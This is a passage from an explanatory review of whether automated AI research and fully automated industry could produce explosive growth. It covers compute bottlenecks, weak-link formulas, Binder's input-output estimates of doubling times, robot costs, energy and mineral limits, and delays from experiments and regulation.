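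Davidson's overall estimate, published by Forethought, is a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He expects limited compute to matter little at first and much more later. In the table above, lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but it makes progress three times slower with a thousand times the labour and about forty times slower with a million times the labour.

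### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI (Josephson, 2025), bears on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. It divides improvements to algorithms into those that help models of any size and those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team tested several of these improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth the size of the full model. For each one, they estimated how much more compute the model would need to perform as well without it.

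Three techniques that help models of any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient: layer normalisation, which keeps training stable; a method of representing word order; and FlashAttention, which reduces how much data the chip has to move. Josephson estimates that the transformer brought gains of 10 to 50 times for large models, and that improvements like this, which depend on scale, account for perhaps 99 percent of the algorithmic progress he reviewed. Gundlach and colleagues, who also tested innovations on small models, found a similar pattern.

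Small tests can make a good idea look useless. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had plenty of memory, so its benefits weren't apparent. It became important when models grew. An AI researcher with access to only a few chips might have tried it and abandoned it.

Josephson accepts Davidson's point that researchers don't need to test every idea at full scale, but he doubts that tiny experiments are enough. A "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most academic researchers have. He thinks experiments of this size often reveal which ideas will work at scale. If so, a developer's existing chips could support a lot of further progress. OpenAI's 620,000 chips could run about 6,000 experiments at once, at 100 chips each. That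 is a lot for human researchers, but too few to keep millions of AIs busy.

DeepSeek's experience supports both sides of the argument. Training its V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. So a company with limited hardware could use better algorithms to compete with one that had far more. But 2.8 million hours is still about 2,000 chips running for two months, and Josephson says that DeepSeek gained most from algorithms that work best at scale.

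His evidence is limited because the team didn't train large models. The biggest gains in it come from earlier publications, and nearly all of them belong to the transformer and its derivatives, a single exceptional invention that is a weak basis for predicting how the next one will behave. The tests also left out reasoning methods and the training that follows a model's main run, which often use smaller models but many experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might improve these predictions, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

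AI might also speed up only the improvements that are easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that later stall. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new networks. Suppose two parts of a model each use half its compute, and AI improves one of them until it uses almost none. The model becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other part hasn't changed. Similarly, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double its speed.

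### The weak-link formula

The same reasoning applies to research as a whole. If AI makes most of the work *g* times as fast but a share *s* still takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*g*).

By Amdahl's law, if *s* is 5 percent, making everything else ten times as fast makes research 6.9 times as fast, and making everything else a hundred times as fast makes research 16.8 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, research would be only 20 times as fast. The remaining 5 percent might be tasks that AI can't do, or time spent waiting for experiments.

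The limit of 20 assumes that research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. If only people can judge which results are promising, for example, AI could test more ideas thoroughly and leave fewer decisions to judgement. Tadepalli derives a limit that allows for this:

maximum speed-up = (1/*s*)^(1/(1−σ)).

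Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and people spend all their time on the tasks that AI can't do. If σ is 0, the limit for a 5 percent share is again 20. It rises to 400 if σ is 0.5, and to about 2,200 at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. A small amount of human work is therefore a severe limit only if other work can't replace much of it.

### More tasks and cheaper AI

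A fixed stock of chips also limits how much research AIs can do. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips to run AIs that do the work of 9,000 more. However many kinds of task the AIs learn to do, the total can't exceed the work of 10,000 researchers, because the same compute has to cover every task. That limit rises only if the AIs get more work done with the same compute.

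Reducing the compute AI needs to run isn't enough by itself either, because the tasks AI can't do would still hold research back. Tadepalli therefore concludes that progress accelerates on fixed chips only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks and needs less compute to run, and both happen fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Extra progress on one can't make up for too little progress on the other.

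Tadepalli measures how quickly AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If people did 5 percent of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 2 percent and raise the ceiling from 20 to 50, even when tasks can't replace each other.

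Part of this growth comes from additional training compute, and that part would stop if the number of chips were fixed. He attributes 46 percent of the growth to software, which alone would double the time horizon about every 285 days. He thinks that is probably still fast enough.

Progress in running AI with less compute is less certain. He estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research labour at leading companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency is growing only slightly faster than the labour that produces it. Both of his conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, and running efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the data are poor. The estimates of efficiency growth that he pools range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold.

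The simulations also assume there is always enough compute for experiments, so they can't settle the dispute about σ for chips and labour. On the other hand, the model never reaches full automation, and it represents AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

### Feedback from better chips

All these limits are tightest when the number of chips is fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider what happens when AI also improves the chips. Better software speeds up chip research, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Higher economic output also pays for more chips and more research. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops combined are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

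In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and modeled growth becomes infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same four authors, finds that automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector would be enough for growth to keep accelerating. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because chip research has faced much weaker diminishing returns than other fields.

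These figures assume that the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, which rules out a weak-link ceiling. They show how strong the feedback could be without bottlenecks, but not that it would overcome them. When the four authors allow for bottlenecks, additional AI workers become less and less useful, and growth trails off unless AI keeps learning new tasks quickly enough. In the simple weak-link formula, halving the human share doubles the ceiling, so a limit on research today may not apply a year later. But Chan and colleagues point out that there is little data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

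More chips also raise the ceiling on research directly. In the formula for labour and compute, doubling both doubles output, so doubling the chips doubles the ceiling. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. If that continued and the extra chips went to experiments, a ceiling of six times today's pace would rise to more than 60 times within two years. If companies instead used the extra chips to make their largest training runs bigger, the number of full-scale experiments might not rise at all. New chips also take years to design and manufacture, so they would help an acceleration over several years more than one within months.

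Estimates so far suggest that the software loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the gain per point has been increasing.

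### Work that has to happen in order

Even with unlimited chips, some experiments would still take time. Training changes a model's parameters in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. A company can spread each step over many chips, but only up to a point. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more compute allows more experiments to run at the same time, but shortening a single experiment requires new technology, such as faster chips.

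This matters most for the main training runs, which can take months. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a 90-day run could take nine days. But a developer that uses the whole gain to save time gets the same model sooner rather than a better one. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much of the delay developers can avoid by shortening runs this way or by improving models they have already trained.

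Ordinary experiments cause smaller delays of the same kind. If researchers spend a week planning each experiment and a week running it, and need each result before planning the next, they complete 26 rounds a year. AI researchers who think instantly would complete 52, however many of them there are. They could progress faster by learning more from each round or by testing many possibilities at once. They could also run smaller experiments, which finish sooner and use fewer chips, but how much this helps depends on how well small experiments predict large-scale results.

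No company could have enough chips to try every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single zero or one, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

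Coordination also limits how many researchers can be useful, because they have to divide up the work and combine what they find. Trammell calls the methods for doing this "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AIs work together on one project, are an example. Most economic models leave this technology out and assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

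If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with technology in general, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. An estimate of *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, though an estimate below 1 is still evidence against it.

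AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, at least at first. New copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but that its timing is harder to forecast than existing models suggest. To measure how many AI agents can usefully work together, he proposes giving larger and larger groups the same task for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

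Current AIs also tend to think alike, so extra copies of one model are less useful than the same number of different researchers. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can retrain each copy differently.

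## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

AI researchers who run short of chips need more chip factories, and those need more power plants and mines. Today people build and run all of these, so the number of workers limits how fast industry can expand. If machines could do the workers' jobs, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Physical production could then grow faster and faster without human labour, a process called an industrial explosion.

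In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to make millions of robots even if they already had a perfect design. AI is also likely to learn physical work later than office work, because recordings of physical work are expensive to collect.

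### Machines that build machines

Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines and makes only two products, machines and steel. In a year, one machine can either build two new machines or make 20 tonnes of steel. Each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel.

If 50 machines build machines, they make 100 new ones in a year and use 1,000 tonnes of steel, which is what the other 50 produce. The economy starts the next year with 200 machines. No other division of the work produces more machines. If 60 machines were assigned to build machines, the other 40 would make only 800 tonnes of steel, enough for 80 new machines.

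If the machines need no operators, the economy can double every year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum growth rate for any number of products. The economy reaches it only if it makes its products in the best proportions and reinvests everything it can. If people took half of the new machines for their own use, the economy would grow by 50 percent a year and double in about 1.7 years.

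Now suppose each machine needs an operator and there are only 100 operators. Any machines beyond the first 100 would stand idle, so nobody would build them. Owners would replace machines that wear out and use the remaining capacity to make things for people. Real economies similarly consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment and buildings.

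### A calculation for 402 industries

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies von Neumann's method to the United States. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people do, but that technology otherwise stays the same. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings.

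The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good five-year forecast for an ordinary economy, but an automated economy would differ from today's far more than the US economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

Binder sets out the calculation in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). If nobody consumes anything, every industry's output has three uses:

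*x* = *Ux* + *Wx* + *gSx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ux* is what industries use up in production, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel. *Wx* is the output that replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. *Sx* is the stock of equipment and buildings that industries need to produce *x*, and *g* is the growth rate, so *gSx* is the new equipment and buildings added each year. The maximum growth rate is the value of *g* at which these three uses take up all of every industry's output. Output then doubles every 0.69/*g* years.

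Binder finds that a fully automated US economy could double its physical output about once a year. With construction delays it would still take well under two years, and if people consumed half of the output it would take 20 months. The technical series adds the costs and delays one by one. In this table, each row also includes everything in the rows above it:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time running day and night |
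|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and compute replace the workers | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 months | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter service, and buildings 6 | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume nearly half of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The 20-month figure is roughly twice the doubling time in the right-hand column before mining costs and delays. With these included, the series gives 26 months.

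Delays matter more when growth is fast, because materials waiting in an unfinished factory could have gone into machines that were already building more machines. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its materials for about three months on average, since builders install some at the start and some just before it opens.

In this economy, machinery would make up 17 percent of output instead of today's 1 percent, and construction nearly 20 percent instead of 5. Growth would not depend on whether AI could replace doctors or babysitters, because building more factories does not require them. Binder measures the quantity of goods rather than their value because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. A yearly doubling by his measure might therefore not count as a doubling under Christiano's test, which uses economic output.

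Binder gets similar growth rates from data on other rich countries, so the result isn't specific to the US. A more serious weakness is that the tables combine many products into each industry. One commenter argued that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so chipmakers could compensate for long lead times by expanding more. He acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. Extra steel or buildings can't replace a missing chip, so answering this question requires data on individual products.

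### What a robot costs

The calculation requires robots that can do physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. On this view, robot hands are already good enough for a lot of work, and robots have mostly lacked a capable mind to control them.

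Robots would also be cheap compared with people. At $30 an hour, human labor costs $5,040 for a 168-hour week, so a $30,000 robot that did the same work around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. Humanoid robots use much the same parts as cars, so Binder expects them to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make them in similar numbers. Unitree already charges about $13,500 for a child-sized model, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell its larger Optimus for $20,000.

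The payback time depends on the robot's price and how well it works. A $150,000 robot would take 30 weeks to pay for itself, and so would a $30,000 robot that worked at a fifth of human speed. This calculation also leaves out electricity, repairs and compute. Compute adds little, based on the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of the compute needed to match the brain is right, the server could replace about 130 workers, at about $3,300 each.

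A six-week payback does not mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks. A robot's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the factory makes robots for years. To keep doubling the robots, owners would also have to double the factories, mines and power plants they depend on. The payback calculation shows only that replacing workers would not be the expensive part. If robots and compute both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's operating hours.

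Automation may not need robots as versatile as people. *Toward deep automation* argues that the hardest tasks to automate are often rare ones outside the normal flow of production, so automating them matters least. It puts more weight on automating the design and construction of specialised machines, because designing and building them is often what makes high-volume production expensive to set up.

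### Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries. In the two-product example, suppose that 80 of the 100 machines make food and clothing that people can't do without. The other 20 can double every year, but the total rises to only 120 after one year, then to 160, 240 and 400 over the next three. The first doubling of the total takes about two and a half years, and the second takes about one and a half.

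The US economy starts in a similar position, with many shops, houses and offices but few factories that make machine tools. Binder models the change with a simplified table of 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small and can draw resources from the rest of the economy. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and expanding it requires a lot of equipment.

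| Electricity output, before construction delays | At today's operating hours | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. If construction is delayed by half a year and people consume half of what the economy produces, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Binder considers electricity the best single measure of the economy's size, since almost every industry needs energy.

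The number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million in four years and hundreds of millions in eight. As a check, Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate, based on the supply of robot parts, that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand were extremely high.

Taking apart existing physical capital would save a few months at most, because people need most of the equipment to produce everyday goods, and much of the rest is housing, which isn't useful for making machines. Starting with less money would matter less than one might expect, because a small automated sector that reinvests everything eventually outgrows the economy around it. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of output into automated industry each year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent.

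The model is optimistic in assuming that a planner always knows the best investment and that automated industry works well from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes and need time to learn how to build automated factories. The model may be too pessimistic in another way, because companies may have built many more robots and machine tools by the time human-level AI arrives. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, so demand for workers might not collapse in the early years, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

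### Minerals, energy and climate

Ore depletion would slow growth only slightly. Mining is about 1 percent of output, so the economy could afford to spend several times as much on it. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would add about a week to the doubling time.

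Copper supply would probably limit growth more than the supply of any other important metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about that much again. Average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5 percent now. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder estimates that ore grades would approach that barrier when the economy reaches ten times its present size. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and transformers would be about 1.3 times as large.

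Oil would run out much sooner. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large as today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Natural gas could support growth to about eight or ten times today's size, and coal could support much more. Burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, so the economy would have to electrify to avoid this.

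Electrification slows growth because solar and nuclear plants need more equipment for each unit of energy. With costs projected for 2030, the doubling time before counting construction delays rises from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Another commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too low. At today's costs, he expects an electrified economy's doubling time to be closer to two years than one.

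*Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) also finds that energy could determine whether growth continues. In its economic model, an energy source must return enough energy for each unit that people invest in obtaining it. Only a manufactured source, such as solar panels, can fuel growth in the long run. If oil or gas deposits yield too little, the economy can't reinvest enough energy to keep opening new ones, which Lemoine calls "energy-scarce degrowth". Solar panels can avoid this if robots make them and those robots are made with robots and energy, which is the loop Binder describes.

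Even solar power has a limit on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that industry could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, which is about 10^16 watts. The world now uses about 1.8 × 10^13 watts, so energy use could grow about 550-fold, or a little over nine doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in about a decade, unless it produced much more from each unit of energy. They also warn that producing much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on.

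### If one task in 20 still needs a person

Automation may leave some physical tasks to people. Binder doesn't think this would prevent an industrial explosion, because workers could move from the tasks AI had taken over to those that remained. If people did one task in 20, each product would need a twentieth as much human labour as before, so the same workforce could support 20 times as much production.

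Growing 20-fold takes a little more than four doublings. In Binder's model of the slower start, electricity output takes five to eight years to reach eight times today's level even without construction delays, so engineers would have several years to automate the remaining tasks. If they didn't finish, the economy would be back where it is now, with more machines than people could use.

The factor of 20 assumes that the freed workers can do the tasks that remain. Office workers could probably learn to clear a jammed conveyor belt. But if the last task needed a skill that only a few thousand people had, their number would limit production until others learned the skill. A rare skill needed for 1 percent of the work could therefore limit production more than a common skill needed for 5 percent.

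### From human labour to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. It starts with people doing physical work on instructions from AI, then moves to factories run entirely by robots, and finally to machines too small to see. They call their article a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the stage with human workers, phones or other sensors would show an AI what each worker was doing, and the AI would give advice and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to make individual workers about twice as productive. Better management would triple the average firm's output, because the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm from the same inputs. The number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Multiplying the three effects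 gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase. The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this increase could happen within a few years.

That seems too high for physical production as a whole. The figures for workers and firms come partly from studies of performance within particular jobs and industries, and the gains may not multiply. Most manual workers are also limited more by machines and materials than by instructions. US power plants already run at about 73 percent of capacity and mines at about 85 percent, according to data that Binder cites. Running them at full capacity would raise their output by less than half. A tenfold increase would need many more power plants and mines, and Binder expects electricity to take about four years to double even with robots available.

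Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year for robot factories. The first compares the value US manufacturers add in a year with the value of their equipment and buildings, which is about twice as large. The equipment and buildings could therefore produce their own replacement value in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think expert AI management could cut this to between six months and a year. They expect construction time to lengthen the doubling time somewhat, and round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the cost of labour.

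The other estimate is based on how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average person, so it would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots would have to build new factories, and doing that in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of today's robot prices. They give this method less weight than the other one.

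A doubling time of one year is much faster than the last doubling in the world's robots, which took six years, but only about twice as fast as the peak growth of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. The article gives the initial doubling time as about a year in one part and a few years in another.

Their agreement with Binder adds less confidence than it might seem to, because Binder helped suggest their first method and both analyses use US government data on equipment and output. If those data are misleading about how quickly industry could copy itself, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

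Both may also be too slow, because they mostly assume today's production methods. Binder calculates that with methods designed for cheap robot labour, but no new inventions, the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months. Factories wouldn't need offices, canteens or vehicles with driver's cabs. Owners could build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, since the economy would grow so quickly that a machine lasting 30 years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all of that time.

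A fully automated industry could also go back to older methods. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, so it now needs more equipment for each unit of output. Binder's example is a steel mill that had 50 workers in 1947 and would have five today, but with far more machinery. When robots are cheap, the older mill is the better choice. In his model, using 1947 methods where they are better and modern ones elsewhere speeds up growth substantially. He is less confident in the comparison for goods that have changed a lot since then, and most confident in the savings from removing offices and other things that only people need.

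Construction delays make it hard to go much faster. In Binder's simplest version, machines would make new machines at a rate *c* if there were no delay. With a delay of *L* years before each new machine starts work, the growth rate *g* is

*g* = *c* × e^(−*gL*).

If *c* is 0.8 a year and the delay is six months, output doubles every 14 months. If the machines were ten times as productive, output would still take about three and a half months to double. For output to double in weeks, industry would also have to build and install its equipment in weeks.

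### Doubling in days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar's final stage is the most speculative. It relies on nanotechnology, meaning atomic-scale machines that could build a very wide range of structures. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built such a system, and Davidson and Hadshar do not estimate when anyone could. They note that smaller things are generally faster to build, partly because they have more surface area for their size and can take in materials more quickly.

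They get to a doubling time of days or weeks in two ways. First, they assume that robots get cheaper as industry makes more of them. In most industries they looked at, production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and they expect one to five doublings for robots. When a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time.

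If costs halve after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The doubling time is then about six and a half weeks. Davidson and Hadshar continue this pattern from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 10^14, the number that 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight could power if each robot used as much energy as a human body. This billionfold increase brings the doubling time down to a few hours in their middle case.

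But robots need mines, power plants and factories to be useful, and the world already has many of these. The same sunlight allows about nine doublings from today's total energy use, instead of 30. In the middle case, industry would be doubling about every six weeks when it reached that limit. If costs halved only after every five doublings, each doubling would still take more than three months at that point. Davidson and Hadshar note that any type of equipment whose cost fell slowly could hold back the rest.

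Their other argument is an analogy with living things. Under ideal conditions, a pair of fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Both have brains and bodies that respond to their surroundings, so Davidson and Hadshar treat them as evidence that fairly complex things can copy themselves quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* uses similar reasoning to suggest that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy itself.

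Comparing an automated industry to flies and rats leaves out most of what the industry would have to do. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an automated industry would have to collect its own energy and turn rock into metal and chips. Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, stable structures. Living things therefore show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anything able to rebuild a modern economy could copy itself that fast. They don't set an upper limit on speed either, since evolution never selected for building factories.

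Energy sets a more direct limit on growth. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day needs ten days to generate the energy that went into it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can generate the energy to make more panels, even if nothing else limits it. Binder calculates that today's solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used along its supply chain, not counting the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels.

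He then designs a solar system for the fastest possible growth. The panels are thin plastic films that lie on the ground and last one year, and cheap iron batteries store power for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system produces as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including the energy to build the factories and the time to make and install everything, the energy supply could double in 16 days at best. Other versions, with longer transport delays, take up to about a month.

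This makes doubling in weeks look physically possible for energy, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could grow that fast. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips may take longer to reproduce because they need longer supply chains. Some of the solar technology is also unproven on a large scale. Researchers have tested one of the battery's key materials for only hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year.

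Nobody has built this kind of nanotechnology, and it would face many of the same limits. If it relied on batteries to store power overnight and long lines to send it across a country, Binder expects its energy supply would take weeks to double. He thinks the supply might double in several days, but only if the nanotechnology did all its work close to where it collected sunlight.

A less exotic possibility is to shrink ordinary factories. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size. He estimated that a miniature machine economy could double in about five weeks and later use some of its capacity to make full-sized goods. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up when shrunk, and his estimate was much cruder than Binder's.

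### Possible growth and likely growth

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast an economy could expand if its owners put expansion above everything else, but not whether AI will learn to do all physical work, how much people will choose to reinvest, or what governments will allow.

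Binder's claim in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is conditional on full automation. He argues that economists who predict growth of a few percent a year are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. His calculation is a strong objection to expecting full automation and ordinary growth together, but it doesn't estimate how likely either is.

Owners might not reinvest so much, because production today serves people, who might not want twice as many goods every year. A commenter on the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Demand would last for a while, since Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, growth at the maximum rate would need some other purpose, such as an arms race or a vast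 project that the owners cared about.

Binder thinks competition would give countries and companies a strong reason to keep expanding, provided that they have rivals and that those rivals have also automated. If two countries started out equal and could grow at 0.8 a year, then after two years a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the production of one that reinvested half. Companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals in the same way.

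## How much would science, regulation and slow adoption delay the change?

Binder's doubling times are for an economy that uses existing technology and starts building as soon as it has the materials. New medicines and machines take longer, because researchers have to test them, governments have to approve them, and people have to adopt them.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once intelligence is plentiful, progress depends on whatever is still scarce, such as time for experiments, data or people's consent. Similarly, an air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from training another pilot. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these shortages, but not immediately.

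### Experiments on living things

Cells take time to grow and animals take time to age, so many laboratory procedures last days or weeks, animal experiments can last months, and experiments on people often last years. An AI can't shorten these experiments just by thinking faster, though it may need fewer of them.

Suppose a drug takes two years to design, one year to test in animals, six years to test in people and one year to get through official review. If AI designed it instantly, the total would fall from ten years to eight. To save much more than that, AI would have to shorten the trials.

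Amodei thinks this is possible because trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of the drug's effect compared with the natural variation between patients. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Better drugs would therefore need smaller trials, and regulators also have faster procedures for them. But a small, short trial can miss side effects that are rare or take years to appear.

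His main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been possible. Vaccines are a favourable case. They protect people within weeks, the disease was spreading so fast that trials gave results quickly, and scientists had worked on mRNA for many years. Drugs against ageing are at the other extreme, because ageing takes decades. To test them quickly, researchers would need a biomarker, a measurement that shows early whether a drug is slowing ageing. Validating the biomarker would also be slow, because researchers would have to check it against how long people lived.

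AI could also reduce the number of trials by predicting more accurately which drugs will work. Amodei suggests that these predictions could come from better experiments on cells and animals, or from simulations. Until researchers trust these methods, they will have to keep checking the predictions in people.

### Missing data

Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better with the same measurements, though it might help build a bigger accelerator sooner. Biologists have a lot of data, but much of it is noisy or mixes the effect they care about with thousands of others.

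In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reply that AI could get more out of existing data and replace some physical experiments with simulations. They also expect it to design much better experiments, since it could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on each one.

This works less well for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 days.

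Some of the missing data is about ordinary work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. An AI has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing what it learns.

Learning on the job is slow because mistakes can do damage. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because they couldn't put unsafe cars on millions of roads to collect data.

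Testing before release doesn't always reveal problems. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. A human-level AI might have noticed this mistake in advance, but it would still have to convince hospitals that it hadn't made a subtler one.

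### Law and consent

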